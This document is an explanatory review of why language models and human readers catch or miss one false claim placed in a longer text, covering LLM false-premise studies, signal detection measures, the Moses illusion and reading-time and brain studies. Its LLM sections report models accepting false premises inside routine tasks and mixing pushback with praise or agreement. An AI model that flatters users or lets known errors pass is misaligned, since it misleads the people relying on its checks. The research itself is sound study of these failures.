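# How surrounding text affects whether language models catch a single false claim

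## What it means to catch one false claim in a text

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting it one piece at a time. People use these models to summarise, search and check documents, some of which contain mistakes. A model that corrects a false statement shown on its own may not correct it in a long report, or when the user has asked for something other than a check. To find out when this happens, researchers insert one false statement, called the inserted falsehood, into a text that is otherwise true or consistent. They then vary the surrounding text, which means everything else the model receives, including the instructions.

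The sentence "Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species* in 1869" is false, because the book came out in 1859. A model that receives only this sentence has little else to respond to and will usually supply the right year. If the sentence appears halfway through a two-page biography of Darwin that is otherwise correct, the date is one detail among dozens. If the model receives the same biography with the request "summarise this in 50 words", the summary may contain 1869, 1859, or no date.

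Suppose the summary contains 1869. The model may have missed the error and processed the wrong year just as it would have processed the right one. Or it may have registered the error but not reported it, because fifty words left no room for a remark or because a summary should give what the document says. The user reads the same summary in both cases. The model has reported the error only if it adds something like "the book in fact appeared in 1859". Going along with a falsehood (answering or continuing as if it were true, without flagging it) can therefore have either cause, and it is not a failure if the user wanted a faithful summary.

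A summary that gives the correct date, 1859, is also hard to interpret. The model may have noticed the error and corrected it without saying so, or it may have written the date it learned in training without comparing it with the one in the biography. Either way, the user does not learn that the biography is wrong.

Models can correct a false claim far less often when it appears inside a task than when it stands alone. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 300 false premises, which are false statements that a request takes for granted. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of them when they stood alone and 10.0% when they appeared inside a routine task request. These rates don't show whether the model missed the errors or detected them without correcting them, so the team also measured how improbable the false words were to a smaller model, Qwen3.5-9B. Across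 the premises, this improbability correlated at 0.96 between the requests that drew a correction and those that did not. The task evidently had not disrupted how the model processed the claim. It is less certain that the model had recognised the claim as false, since an odd but true sentence would also be improbable in both settings.

Psychological theories of reading also distinguish detecting an inconsistency from what the reader does afterwards, such as trying to resolve it. In *Validation Processes and Reading Purpose*, van Moort, Koornneef and colleagues (2022) asked people to read either for study or for general comprehension, and treated slower reading at a faulty sentence as the sign of detection. They found no evidence that reading purpose affected detection, but it did affect what readers remembered the next day.

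Models can also report a false claim more or less clearly. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) gave seven models the same false statements in two ways: with the question "Is the following statement true?", and in a request from a student or professor for search terms or papers on the subject. When asked for search terms or papers, the models pushed back somewhere in 65.3% of responses. But 29.4% of all responses to those requests mixed pushback with praise or agreement, and many objections were indirect, such as calling a false statement an oversimplification. A scorer who counts any hint of doubt as a report will get a higher figure than one who requires the word "false", and a user may not realize that an indirect objection means the statement is false.

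### Conflict with knowledge, conflict with the text

Nothing in the Darwin sentence itself shows that it is wrong. A reader catches the error by knowing the right date and recalling it while reading. When the reader is a model, researchers call this a knowledge conflict, meaning that the prompt contradicts the model's stored knowledge.

Suppose instead that the biography also gives Darwin's birth year as 1809 and says he was fifty when the book appeared. A reader who has never heard of Darwin can now find the mistake by adding fifty to 1809. This is an in-text contradiction. Finding it takes no outside knowledge of the subject, but the reader has to connect statements that may be pages apart and infer that they conflict. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, grade contradictions by how much inference they require. Explicit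 contradictions can be found by comparing two passages, with at most one step of inference, while implicit ones take at least two steps.

A sentence can contradict what readers already know or what the text has led them to expect. In *Validation*, van Moort, Koornneef and van den Broek (2018) tested both, using four versions of each of 80 short historical texts. One text described the building of the Statue of Liberty. In some versions the fundraising went well, and in others money problems made it look as if the statue would never be finished. The key sentence then said either that France delivered the statue or that it did not, so a false sentence could fit the story and a true one could clash with it. The 58 students took longer to read false key sentences than true ones (2,345 against 2,085 milliseconds), and longer to read sentences that clashed with the story than those that fitted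 it (2,311 against 2,119). The slowdown carried over to the next sentence only when the key sentence was false, which suggests that the two checks work somewhat differently. The researchers note that in both cases the new sentence and the information that contradicts it must be active in memory together.

Whether a false claim creates a knowledge conflict also depends on what the particular model knows. Xu, Qi and colleagues (2024) warn in their survey, *Knowledge Conflicts for LLMs*, that a test set has to match the knowledge of the model under test. A model that thinks *Origin* appeared in 1869 has no conflict to notice when a text gives that date. The survey also describes conflicts within a model's own memory, where rewording a question changes the answer. For such facts, there is no single answer to what the model knows. This dependence on the model's knowledge is the main reason for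 showing each falsehood alone first. If the model accepts the falsehood alone, its failure to flag it in a long document isn't evidence about the effect of the surrounding text.

Contradictions between invented facts avoid the problem. In *Language Bias under Conflicting Information in Multilingual LLMs*, Östling and Kurfalı (2026) inserted two sentences into a collection of real news articles. One named John Delcroft as the original lead vocalist of the invented band Cinderfax, and the other named John Ashwren. They then asked who the vocalist was. When the news text was about 1,000 words long, GPT-5.2 gave only one of the two names in each of the 2,400 queries of this type.

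The models may have detected the conflict without reporting it, because the prompt told them to answer with only the full name. When the researchers dropped that instruction in some further runs, models mentioned the conflict more often, though they still missed a large majority. The researchers had also set the reasoning models to their lowest effort. Östling and Kurfalı cite earlier work in which top models, when explicitly asked to look for contradictions, found about 60% of the planted ones.

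### What can vary around a falsehood

Length is the most obvious feature of surrounding text. Coherence is how well the sentences connect with and support one another. A biography is more coherent than the same sentences in random order. Fit is how closely the false item is related in meaning to the topic. "Darwin published *Origin* in 1869" fits a biography of Darwin far better than "Napoleon published *Origin* in 1859". Good fit can hide an error. For example, people asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark may answer without noticing that the ark was Noah's.

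Position also matters. When Yang and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B summarise passages about different things with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69.0% of the measured influence on the summary. Studies also vary the number of similar statements, such as the other dates and book titles in the biography. In retrieval tests, where a model must find one sentence (the needle) in a long text (the haystack), a passage that resembles the needle but does not answer the question is called a distractor. The task varies too, and may be to check, summarise or translate the text, or to answer a question about something else.

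If the model misses the wrong date once the biography grows from two pages to twenty, length is only one of the possible reasons. The date is also further from the request and sits among many more dates. The text probably covers more subjects, such as geology and family illness, and a 50-word summary has to leave out nearly everything. But the extra pages may also mention the correct year, which would turn a pure knowledge conflict into a contradiction and make the error easier to find.

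*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) points out that shortening a text raises the same difficulty, because a cut can remove useful content as well as irrelevant content. Chroma, a company that makes databases for AI applications, adds that tasks themselves often become harder as inputs grow. Researchers have tried several ways around this. *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* (2025) padded prompts with blank space and moved the relevant passage to just before the question. This increased length while adding little distraction or distance between the passage and the question, but performance still fell. It also fell when *A Controllable Examination for Long-Context Language Models* (2025) held length fixed and raised the density of distractors. *MUDDLE* (2026) added documents of equal length that were either close to the topic or random. For GPT-5 mini, the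 close ones did more damage and the random ones did almost none, although the effect was small.

*Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) concludes that rival statements account for most of the loss in retrieval as texts get longer, and disputes the remaining evidence that length alone has an effect. I would not assume the same is true of error detection, because in all of these tests the model is told what to look for. But the method of changing one feature while holding the others constant also works for studying error detection.

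### From prompt to answer

Before a language model processes a prompt, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a long list of numbers. The context window is the maximum number of tokens the model can process at once, including the instructions, the document and the answer so far. Some models now have context windows of a million tokens, enough for several long books.

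The lists of numbers then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention combines each token's information with information from earlier tokens. It scores the earlier tokens for relevance to the current one, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and blends in their information in those proportions. At "1869", much of the weight might go to "Darwin" and "published". Other parts of each layer add knowledge stored in the numerical settings fixed during training. After the last layer, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

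This sequence has no separate stage that looks up each statement in a list of facts. Any checking happens inside the same computation that produces the answer. After "published *On the Origin of Species* in", a model that has learned the date will give 1859 a high probability and 1869 a low one. That low probability is the surprise that Chen and colleagues measured. But the model predicts its answer later, from everything in the window, including the request for a 50-word summary. The request makes some continuations likely, but perhaps not a remark about Darwin's dates. Many recent models write out reasoning before they answer, so an objection can appear in the reasoning but not in the final text.

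### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for flagging

When a reader tries to pick out the false claims in a set, the hit rate is the share of false claims the reader flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of true claims the reader flags. A reader who flags everything has a hit rate of 100% but also a false-alarm rate of 100%, so the hit rate alone doesn't show whether a reader can tell false claims from true ones.

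Signal detection theory, a framework common in psychology and engineering, separates two things that together produce these rates. Imagine that every claim gives the reader some amount of suspicion, on average more for false claims than for true ones, and that the reader flags any claim above a certain threshold. Sensitivity is how far apart the two averages lie, measured in units of the spread around them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas, with H for the hit rate and FA for the false-alarm rate:

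d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ (z(H) + z(FA))

Here d′ is the sensitivity and c the threshold, also known as the criterion. The function z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so that z(0.50) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that the reader cannot tell true from false. A positive c means a reader slow to flag, and a negative c one quick to flag. Here are three imaginary readers:

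| Reader | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.69 | 0.31 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.93 | 0.69 | 1.0 | −1.0 |
| C | 0.93 | 0.31 | 2.0 | −0.5 |

For reader A, z(0.69) is about 0.5 and z(0.31) about −0.5, which gives a d′ of 1.0. Reader B catches 24 more falsehoods in every hundred than A, but is no better at telling them from truths. B is more suspicious, and so also raises 38 more false alarms. Reader C is better than both at telling falsehoods from truths. A study that reports only hits gives B and C the same score of 93%, so it can't show whether a reader is more discerning or only more suspicious.

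Real models differ in this way. Dong and colleagues tested whether models could judge when to call an external tool. Two of them, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, had almost equal balanced accuracies of 0.65 and 0.64, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it most of the time. The team also shifted the threshold of four models by training each to imitate a copy of itself with altered internal activity, and sensitivity did not change significantly. Changing the wording of a prompt might have a similar effect. *Represented but misread* (2026), a study of whether models can tell AI-written texts from human ones, added a sentence to the prompt giving the share of AI texts as 20, 50 or 80%. This should move the threshold without changing sensitivity.

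The formula for d′ assumes that a model's suspicion has the same spread among true claims as among false ones. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) found unequal spreads in every model it tested. When the spreads are unequal, a d′ calculated from a single pair of rates can change even if only the threshold has moved, so small differences in d′ deserve little weight. The formula also fails when a rate is exactly 0 or 1, because z is then infinite. If an instruction makes a model flag nothing, its answers contain no information about its sensitivity.

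The correction rates that Chen and colleagues report for claims alone and in context are hit rates. The fall from 96.3% to 10.0% shows that GPT-5.1 objected far less often to false claims inside a task. But the model may also object more often to true claims when they appear alone, and in a long document there are many true sentences it could flag by mistake. To check for this, every condition should be run a second time with a true statement in the same place, for example the biography with 1859 in it and the same request for 50 words. *Pushback in a Haystack* contains 895 true statements and 2,685 false ones that could be used for such a comparison.

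## How human readers miss and catch errors

Psychologists tested whether people notice wrong words in sentences long before anyone ran such tests on language models. Their best-known test question is "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?" People usually answer "two", even when they know the ark was Noah's. Erickson and Mattson published the first study of this effect, now called the Moses illusion, in 1981.

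### The Moses question

In Erickson and Mattson's first experiment, people saw questions on a computer, one at a time, for five seconds each. Four of the questions contained an impostor, a wrong name or word in place of the right one. *Moses and the Ark* (Büttner, 2002), a doctoral thesis that tabulates two decades of such experiments, gives the illusion rate for this one as 52.3%, meaning that people answered about half of the four questions as if nothing were wrong.

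People miss false claims even when they know the correct answer. After the main task, Erickson and Mattson asked people the same questions without the false name (who took the animals on the ark?) and excluded the items on which a person didn't know the answer. Beucler, Voudouri and De Neys (2025), in *Moses illusions, fast and slow*, point out that this check is flawed because people are tired by the time they reach it, and having just read about Moses and the ark makes them worse at naming Noah. But the check seems to change little. In an experiment by Speckmann and Unkelbach that Beucler and colleagues cite, excluding the failed items lowered the illusion rate only from 54% to 52%.

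Erickson and Mattson had participants read questions such as "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ..." aloud before answering. People who had just said "Moses" still answered "two", so they had not simply skipped over the name.

The illusion weakened to a rate of 26.5% when Erickson and Mattson turned the questions into statements for people to judge true or false. Büttner compared the two formats directly and also found more illusions with questions, but sentence length and the position of the impostor made no significant difference. People judging a statement are already looking for something false, instead of looking for a number of animals to answer a question.

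Readers miss an impostor much more often when it closely resembles the true name. Almost nobody accepts Nixon in place of Moses on the ark. In a third experiment, Erickson and Mattson compared impostors that resembled the true name in meaning with others that resembled it in sound. Büttner's table gives illusion rates of 33.2% for meaning and 13.5% for sound, but the sound figure averages four items with rates of 0%, 0%, 1% and 53%, so one item accounts for nearly all of it. A Dutch experiment by van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990) gives cleaner evidence on meaning. Participants accepted 29% of false statements when the impostor was closely related to the true name and 16% when it was only loosely related.

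### Partial matching

Reder and Kusbit (1991) tried to find out which step of reading goes wrong. *Partial matching in the Moses illusion* (Kamas, Reder and Ayers, 1996) lists the four explanations that Reder and Kusbit considered. People might notice the wrong name but ignore it out of politeness. They might fail to take the word in. They might retrieve too little from memory to have "Noah" available for comparison. Or they might retrieve the right memory but compare it only roughly with the question.

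People miss impostors even when they are trying to report them, so politeness alone does not explain the illusion. If people noticed the errors and were just too polite to mention them, they should find it easy to report them when asked. Reder and Kusbit gave some participants a "gist" task, in which they had to answer as though the question were correct, and others a "literal" task, in which they had to say "can't say" whenever a question contained an impostor. Participants were slower and made more errors in the literal task. In the first experiment, they responded correctly to 75.6% of questions in the gist task and to 61.7% or 42.1% in the literal task, depending on how many terms in the question related to the fact it asked about. Politeness may still play a part in ordinary conversation, where nobody has asked for corrections and a listener may well notice "Moses" and let it go.

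Reder and Kusbit tested whether people miss a wrong word, such as "Moses" in place of "Noah", because they skip over it. They showed questions one word at a time and recorded how long people spent on each word. Skipping a wrong word should have reduced the time spent on it, but people spent at least as long on the wrong words they missed as on those they caught.

Reder and Kusbit tested the memory explanation by having people study the relevant facts beforehand, for example that Clark Kent becomes Superman in a phone booth. When people had memorised the facts, correct responses in the literal task rose from 35.5% to 59.3%. But across the three experiments that used this kind of preparation, the illusion rate fell only from 35% to 31% in two of them combined and from 29% to 24% in the third. Reder and Kusbit did not count this as a real improvement in detection, so having the right fact fresh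 in memory was evidently not enough for people to catch the error.

The remaining explanation was rough comparison, which Reder and Kusbit called partial matching. On this account, readers compare the concepts in a question with what they remember and accept the question if the two overlap enough. Moses and Noah are both male leaders from the Old Testament, so readers often accept Moses in Noah's place, but Nixon has too little in common with Noah to be accepted. Partial matching is usually useful because people rarely word a question exactly as the listener stored the fact, and a listener who required a perfect match would understand very little.

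Partial matching also explains why the number of related terms in the question mattered. With more of them, correct responses fell in the literal task but not in the gist task. If many details in the question match the story, the one that does not match makes up a smaller share of the comparison. The result suggests that accurate material around an error can help to hide it. However, a question with more terms also gives the reader more to check, which may account for some of the drop.

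### Noticing more, or only flagging more

These experiments mostly counted hits, so they could not show whether readers had become better at detecting errors or just more suspicious. Kamas and colleagues were the first to apply signal detection analysis to the illusion. In one experiment, some students answered questions and said "can't say" to the faulty ones, while others only pressed a button marked "distorted" or "normal".

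The students who only had to check flagged 62% of the faulty questions and 11% of the sound ones, while those who also had to answer flagged 40% and 5%. The checkers were readier to flag any question, but only slightly better at telling faulty questions from sound ones. Calculated from the group averages, sensitivity (d′) is about 1.5 for the checkers and 1.4 for the answerers, and the threshold for flagging (c) is about 0.46 and 0.95. Kamas and colleagues, using related measures calculated for each student, likewise found a clear difference in threshold and no significant difference in sensitivity. The illusion rate was nearly the same in the two groups, at 38% and 37%. The option to say "don't know", which the answerers used for 19% of the faulty questions, also lowered their hit rate.

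Showing people where to look, by putting the critical word in capitals ("did MOSES take on the ark?"), helped somewhat more. Students still missed 25% of the wrong words, compared with 34% without capitals, averaged over two runs. Capitals also made them more likely to flag sound questions. Kamas and colleagues report a gain in sensitivity beyond this greater readiness to flag questions, but it is small, and d′ calculated from the group averages rises in only one of the two runs.

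Earlier studies had found larger effects of emphasis. Brédart and Modolo (1988) measured an illusion rate of 9.2% for French statements of the form "It was Moses who took two animals of each kind" and 34.1% when the opening phrase stressed the animals instead. They did not test matching true statements with the same emphasis, so Kamas and colleagues suspect that some of the difference came from a shift in people's threshold for calling a statement false. Instructions may shift this threshold too. When van Jaarsveld, Dijkstra and Hermans (1997) told people to focus only on accuracy, not speed, the illusion rate fell from 32.9% to 18.3%, but people also rejected more correct questions.

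Grammar can also make an error harder to notice. Baker and Wagner (1987) gave people short informative paragraphs and asked them to underline anything false. One sentence about bloodletting, for example, mentioned rats instead of leeches. People caught 80% of errors when they were in the main clause, as the sentence's main point, and 69% when they were in a subordinate clause, as a passing detail. When a sentence had two equal clauses joined by "and", people caught about the same share of errors in either one (78% and 79%). Even though they were looking for false information, readers gave less scrutiny to what the sentence presented as incidental.

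### Where to bury the survivors

The case for partial matching rests on ruling out other explanations, which only works if the list of explanations was complete. Barton and Sanford (1993) studied an error that fits this account less well. They asked people where the survivors of a crash should be buried. To see the problem, a reader only has to realise that survivors are alive, not recall a stored fact like "Noah built the ark".

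In the first two experiments Barton and Sanford varied the words for the people in need of burial. Büttner's table gives the share of participants who noticed the problem:

| Whom the question proposes to bury | Share who noticed |
|---|---|
| The survivors | 60% |
| The injured, wounded or maimed | 17.5% |
| The surviving injured, wounded or maimed | 66% |
| The surviving dead | 23% |

An injured person is as alive as a survivor, but the word "injured" only implies this, and few people made the inference. Adding "surviving" raised detection again. "The surviving dead" contradicts itself in two adjacent words, yet more than three-quarters of participants missed the contradiction. The word "dead" fits a question about burial, and that seems to have been enough to make readers stop checking.

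Barton and Sanford then varied the accident, asking about either a plane crash or a bicycle crash in a short questionnaire on social issues. They also varied whether the sentence was active or passive and whether the scenario came early or late. Between 26% and 46% of people noticed the problem with burying survivors in the four plane versions, compared with between 73% and 93% in the four bicycle versions, although the error was the same. A plane crash brings to mind many deaths, so a question about burial seems natural. Few people expect a burial after a bicycle crash, so the question may have seemed strange to readers before they had thought about the word "survivors" at all. If so, the scene made them reconsider the whole question rather than check that word more closely.

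A fourth experiment added information to the scenario. Detection was 76% with no extra information or with irrelevant information, and fell to 49% when the added information was relevant to where to bury people. Everyone noticed the anomaly when the wording directed attention to it. As with the related terms in Reder and Kusbit's questions, the extra information lowered detection by helping readers with the task they had taken on.

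The wrong word in these studies can fit in two ways. Moses resembles Noah, whom he replaces, and also suits the story of the ark, with its animals and flood. Hannon and Daneman (2001) varied the two kinds of fit separately. They used wrong words that were closely related to the right one (strong impostors) or less closely related (weak impostors), and placed each in a question with either a strong or a weak context. People read each question aloud and answered as fast as they could.

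| | Strong context | Weak context |
|---|---|---|
| Strong impostor | 53% detected | 56% detected |
| Weak impostor | 64% detected | 68% detected |

A strong impostor lowered readers' detection rate by 11 or 12 percentage points, while a strong context lowered it by only 3 or 4. The team also measured the participants' abilities. How well people could access their knowledge better predicted whether they would notice a closely related impostor. When the context was strong, the better predictor was working memory span, the amount a person can hold in mind while doing something with it.

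The context effect here is far smaller than Barton and Sanford's, which was about 40 points. The most likely reason is that their bicycle crash made the whole question implausible, whereas weakening the context within a trivia question leaves it about as sensible as before.

Fit can also come from a learned association rather than any real resemblance. Van Oostendorp and Kok (1990) had people memorise arbitrary pairs that each linked an impostor to a word from the setting of a later statement. The pairing raised the illusion rate from 17% to 32% for loosely related impostors and from 30% to 44% for closely related ones, although it made the impostors no more like the people they replaced.

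### When the text contradicts itself

Readers also often miss contradictions within a text, even though they can find these without knowing the subject. Otero and Kintsch (1992) had school students read short science passages containing two contradictory statements, and many failed to report the conflict. They proposed that a reader can settle on one statement so firmly that the other is suppressed while the reader is still making sense of the passage.

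Other researchers measure reading time instead of asking for reports. Albrecht and O'Brien (1993) had people read about a woman named Mary who orders a cheeseburger and fries. An earlier passage described her as either a lover of junk food or a strict vegetarian. Although nobody had asked them to look for inconsistencies, readers took longer over the order when it contradicted the description, even with several sentences in between.

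How much readers slow down depends on how well the wrong word fits, much as the Moses illusion does. Cook and Wei (2019), in *What Can Eye Movements Tell Us about Higher Level Comprehension?*, describe experiments by Cook in which passages introduced an instrument, such as a cello, and several sentences later referred back to it as a cello, a violin or an oboe. People read the later line fastest when it said "cello", more slowly when it said "violin" and slowest when it said "oboe". They read the next sentence about as slowly after "violin" as after "oboe", and faster after "cello". Readers seem to have accepted "violin" on a rough first check and had trouble with it a moment later.

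The effect can disappear when the two mentions are far apart. In a follow-up that Cook and Wei also describe, Rayner and colleagues tracked readers' eyes and varied this distance. Readers spent longer on the wrong instrument and looked back more often when it came in the very next sentence. When it came several sentences later, the researchers found no reliable sign that readers had registered the inconsistency, although they could still look back at the earlier mention. Detection depended on whether readers still had the cello in mind.

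This is hard to reconcile with Mary's cheeseburger, which caused readers trouble even at a distance from the description it contradicted. One possible reason is that calling someone a strict vegetarian affects what readers expect that person to eat, so a cheeseburger brings the description back to mind, while a cello in a story about something else has no similar connection to the rest of the text. The methods also differed. Albrecht and O'Brien timed whole lines, whereas eye tracking can locate a delay at a single word but can miss a slight delay spread over many words.

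The texts in these experiments are all short. The passages that Cook and Wei prepared for their own experiment average about 97 words, and "distant" means a few sentences away. If readers can lose track of a detail within a hundred words, they may miss more contradictions when the two statements are thirty pages apart, but none of these experiments tested that.

### Traces of errors that readers do not report

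A reader who says nothing about Moses may still have reacted to him. Researchers look for such reactions in readers' eye movements, confidence and brain activity.

The most common brain measure is the N400, a negative wave in scalp voltage that peaks about 400 milliseconds after a word appears and is larger when the word is hard to fit with what came before. *Category Mistakes Electrified* (Mankowitz, 2023) reviews what triggers it, including a study in which Hagoort and colleagues had people read that Dutch trains are yellow (true), white (false) or sour (nonsensical). "White" produced a larger N400 than "yellow", so the brain can respond to a plain falsehood within half a second. The response to "white" began as early as the response to "sour" and grew almost as large.

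But a large N400 does not mean that the reader has recognised an error. Kutas and Hillyard found one when a bill was due at the end of the "hour", where people expected "month", though such a bill involves nothing false. Similarly, the improbability that Chen and colleagues measured in a language model does not mean that the model has detected an error.

Sometimes an anomalous word produces a later brain response instead of an N400. In an experiment by Nieuwland and Van Berkum, words that made no sense in their story produced no N400 effect, but did produce a positive wave from about 500 to 600 milliseconds. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Topic Structure Affects Semantic Integration*, cite the interpretation that readers briefly accepted the anomaly and then caught it. Brain responses can also be delayed when an absurd word looks like a sensible one. Loberg, Hautala and colleagues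 (2018), in *Semantic anomaly detection in school-aged children during natural sentence reading*, simultaneously recorded the eye movements and brain activity of 66 Finnish children aged 12 and 13. Some sentences ended in an absurd word only one letter away from a sensible one. The children looked at these words about as long as at other absurd words, but their brain responses came later, as if the sensible word were competing with the absurd one.

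These studies show fast and slow reactions to anomalies in general. To learn whether a missed error leaves a trace, researchers have to match the measurements to what each reader reported, and the evidence on this is more limited. Hannon, Lennertz and Daneman (2007), in *Shallow semantic processing of text*, used sentences such as one about Amanda, who was bouncing all over after too many "tranquillizing sedatives". Readers often failed to report the anomaly, yet eye movements showed that it was being detected during reading. However, an average over many readings can mix people who caught the error with people who did not. *Depth of Processing and Semantic Anomalies*, a doctoral thesis from Glasgow, looked specifically at undetected anomalies. It reports some signs of unconscious processing in both eye movements and brain potentials, but describes the effects as weak and in need of replication.

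Beucler and colleagues asked people trivia questions with and without impostors and had them answer each question twice. Participants had to give their first answer immediately, while also doing a second task, but could take as long as they liked over their final answer. Those who fell for an impostor were less confident in that answer than in their correct answers to normal questions, even when they first answered in a rush. Some participants gave the right response immediately, which contradicts the idea that people can only escape the illusion by stopping to think.

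A reader can be less confident without knowing that Noah belongs in the sentence. They may feel that a question is slightly off without being able to say why, or may find it harder to process because it matches memory imperfectly. We would expect this under partial matching, since a match can be good enough to accept and still be worse than a perfect one. Missing an error and noticing it may therefore be two ends of a scale, with vague unease in between.

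### When context hides an error and when it exposes one

Sometimes a word is wrong only because of the surrounding text. Van Berkum and colleagues had people listen to sentences such as "Jane told her brother that he was exceptionally slow". That sentence is normal on its own, but after a story in which the brother had been very quick, "slow" produced a large N400 effect, beginning 200 to 250 milliseconds after the start of the word. The effect disappeared when the same sentences were presented without the story.

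Context can also make an existing anomaly more disruptive. Liu, Zou and Yang (2026), in *Cognitive processing of semantic mismatch in Chinese reading*, tracked the eyes of 48 native Mandarin speakers as they read sentences in which a waiter poured either boiling hot water or "boiling hot ice cubes" into a teapot. In half the sentences the waiter had just boiled the water, and in the rest the waiter had walked into the kitchen. When a separate group filled in the missing phrase, they gave the expected one 72% of the time after the first kind of opening and 15% after the second. The ice cubes slowed readers in both cases, but by about twice as much when the opening had led them to expect water. The opening did not affect how fast people read the sensible version.

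This result is compatible with the Moses studies if detection depends on how much the false word has in common with the expected one. A question about an ark with two animals of each kind leads readers to expect Noah, but they still miss the error when it names Moses, who is also a man from the Old Testament. Readers who expect boiling water are expecting something hot and liquid, and ice cubes are neither. On this view, a strong context makes readers surer of what *kind* of thing should come next, so they are more likely to notice a word of the wrong kind and to accept a false word of the right kind.

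Hannon and Daneman's results support only half of this. Their strong contexts did lower detection of strong impostors, but detection of weak ones also fell, from 68% to 64%, when it should have risen. Even their weak impostors may have been of roughly the right kind, closer to Moses than to ice cubes. Liu and colleagues also measured how long people looked at a phrase, whereas Hannon and Daneman measured whether people reported the error. The mismatches in Liu and colleagues' study were blatant too, with an average plausibility rating of about 2 out of 7, while a planted error in a document is usually something a careless writer could have written.

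Context can also expose an error by keeping the contradicting fact in the reader's mind. Yang, Chen and colleagues tested this with stories that introduced Zhang, a 16-year-old girl, and ended with people remarking on the wealth of Zhang's parents or, absurdly, of Zhang's son. In between, the story either stayed with Zhang or moved on to other guests at the party. When it stayed with her, "son" produced an N400 effect across much of the scalp. When it moved on, the effect appeared only at the right side and the back of the head, and was followed by a later positive wave, which the researchers link to readers revising their picture of the story.

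The statistical evidence for this contrast is weak, because none of the overall tests of whether a change of topic altered the response to "son" reached the usual 5% significance level. The effect also concerns only the first moments of reading. Another group, who had time to rate the stories from 1 to 5, found the absurd endings about equally implausible whether the topic had changed (1.77) or not (1.84).

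Kamas and colleagues brought facts to mind more directly, by asking another question just before the one with the impostor. Students caught 59% of the impostors after a question that recalled a difference between the impostor and the right answer, such as "What sea did Moses part?" when Moses had replaced Noah. They caught 48% after a question about something the two had in common, such as which religions study the story of Moses, and 47% after an unrelated question. Related questions therefore helped only when they recalled a difference.

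These findings suggest that more text about Darwin does not in itself help or hinder readers of the biography that dates *On the Origin of Species* to 1869. Pages about Darwin's life and work would tend to hide the error, because they lead a reader to expect a mid-nineteenth-century date and 1869 fits. A date of 1689 would stand out. A remark in the preceding sentence that Darwin, born in 1809, was just turning fifty would give the reader a fact that contradicts 1869. If the same remark came several chapters earlier, the reader would have to recall it at the right moment, with no cue to do so from a date that looks plausible.

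## Why surrounding text could help or hinder detection

Surrounding text could affect whether a language model catches an error in at least four ways. It changes which words the model predicts, and it can make the source look more or less reliable. It also adds words that compete for the model's attention, and usually adds true claims that the model could flag by mistake. A short formula describes each mechanism and leads to predictions that an experiment could refute.

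### Expected and unexpected words

Surprisal measures how improbable a model found the word that actually came next:

surprisal = −log₂ P(word | context)

The vertical bar means "given", and the result is in bits. A word with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, and each further halving adds another bit. Psychologists use the same measure. Hale (2001) and Levy (2008) proposed that people find less predictable words harder to process.

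Suppose a model reads "The book came out in" without context and considers all 400 years from 1600 to 1999 equally likely. Each year then has a surprisal of 8.6 bits. If the same words appear in a biography of Darwin, the model might give the correct year, 1859, a probability of 90%, 1869 a probability of 1% and 1689 a probability of 0.001%. The surprisal of 1689 rises to 16.6 bits, but that of 1869 falls to 6.6. Coherent surrounding text can thus make a false claim more surprising, while the claim's fit with that text can make it less so. Similarly, readers may notice ice cubes being poured into a teapot but overlook Moses in place of Noah on the ark.

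However, the biography also gives the model something to compare the date with. Without context, 1859 was no likelier than 1869, but in the biography it is 90 times as likely as 1869. The biography would make a model less likely to catch 1869 if it reacted only to surprising words, and more likely if it compared the date with the year it predicted.

Earlier text can make a word more likely even when the word contradicts that text. *When Context Misleads* (Takmaz, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) measured surprisal, which is higher for less likely words, in ten models that read short Dutch stories. In one story, Megan eats a yellow pear but does not eat a green apple, and the next morning she "again" eats an apple. The word "apple" had higher surprisal in this story than in one where Megan had eaten an apple the day before, but lower surprisal than in an equally incoherent version that had never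 mentioned apples. Eye-tracking experiments with the same stories had shown a similar effect in people, who read the incoherent ending faster if the earlier text contained the matching word.

A biography that mentions that the Suez Canal opened in 1869 should therefore make it harder for a model to notice a later claim that *Origin* appeared that year. If the canal remark made "1869" less surprising but models flagged the date just as often, surprisal would not drive detection. Surprisal cannot be the whole explanation, because in tests by Chen and colleagues it followed nearly the same pattern whether or not the model responded to a request with a correction.

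### Trust in the source

A reader may notice that a claim conflicts with what they know and decide that the text is probably right. Such a reader has neither missed the conflict nor kept quiet about a known error. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which the reader should change their mind:

new odds = old odds × P(source makes the claim if it is true) / P(source makes the claim if it is false)

Suppose a reader gives a claim a 1% chance of being true (odds of 1 to 99). The reader knows nothing about the source and treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally likely (a uniform prior). At this point, the source's assertion doesn't change the odds, because the source is as likely to make the claim if it is false as if it is true.

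The reader then checks 50 other statements from the source and finds them all true. With a uniform prior on the source's accuracy, its expected accuracy after k true statements and no false ones is (k + 1)/(k + 2), which here is 51/52. The source is now 51 times as likely to make the claim if it is true as if it is false. The odds that the claim is true rise to 51 to 99, so the reader's belief in it goes from 1% to about 34%.

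If one of the 50 statements had been false, the ratio would have been 25, and the reader would have given the claim about a 20% chance of being true. The reader's initial belief matters even more. A reader who initially gave the claim a one-in-a-million chance would raise that to only about 1 in 20,000 after 50 true statements. This mechanism should therefore matter most for facts that a model has learned only weakly.

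The accuracy of the source also limits how much a single report can change the odds that a claim is true. A report from a source with accuracy q multiplies those odds by at most q/(1 − q), which is 4 for a source that is right 80% of the time. *Invisibilization as a Source of Probability Bias in Language Models* (2026) expresses this limit in logarithms.

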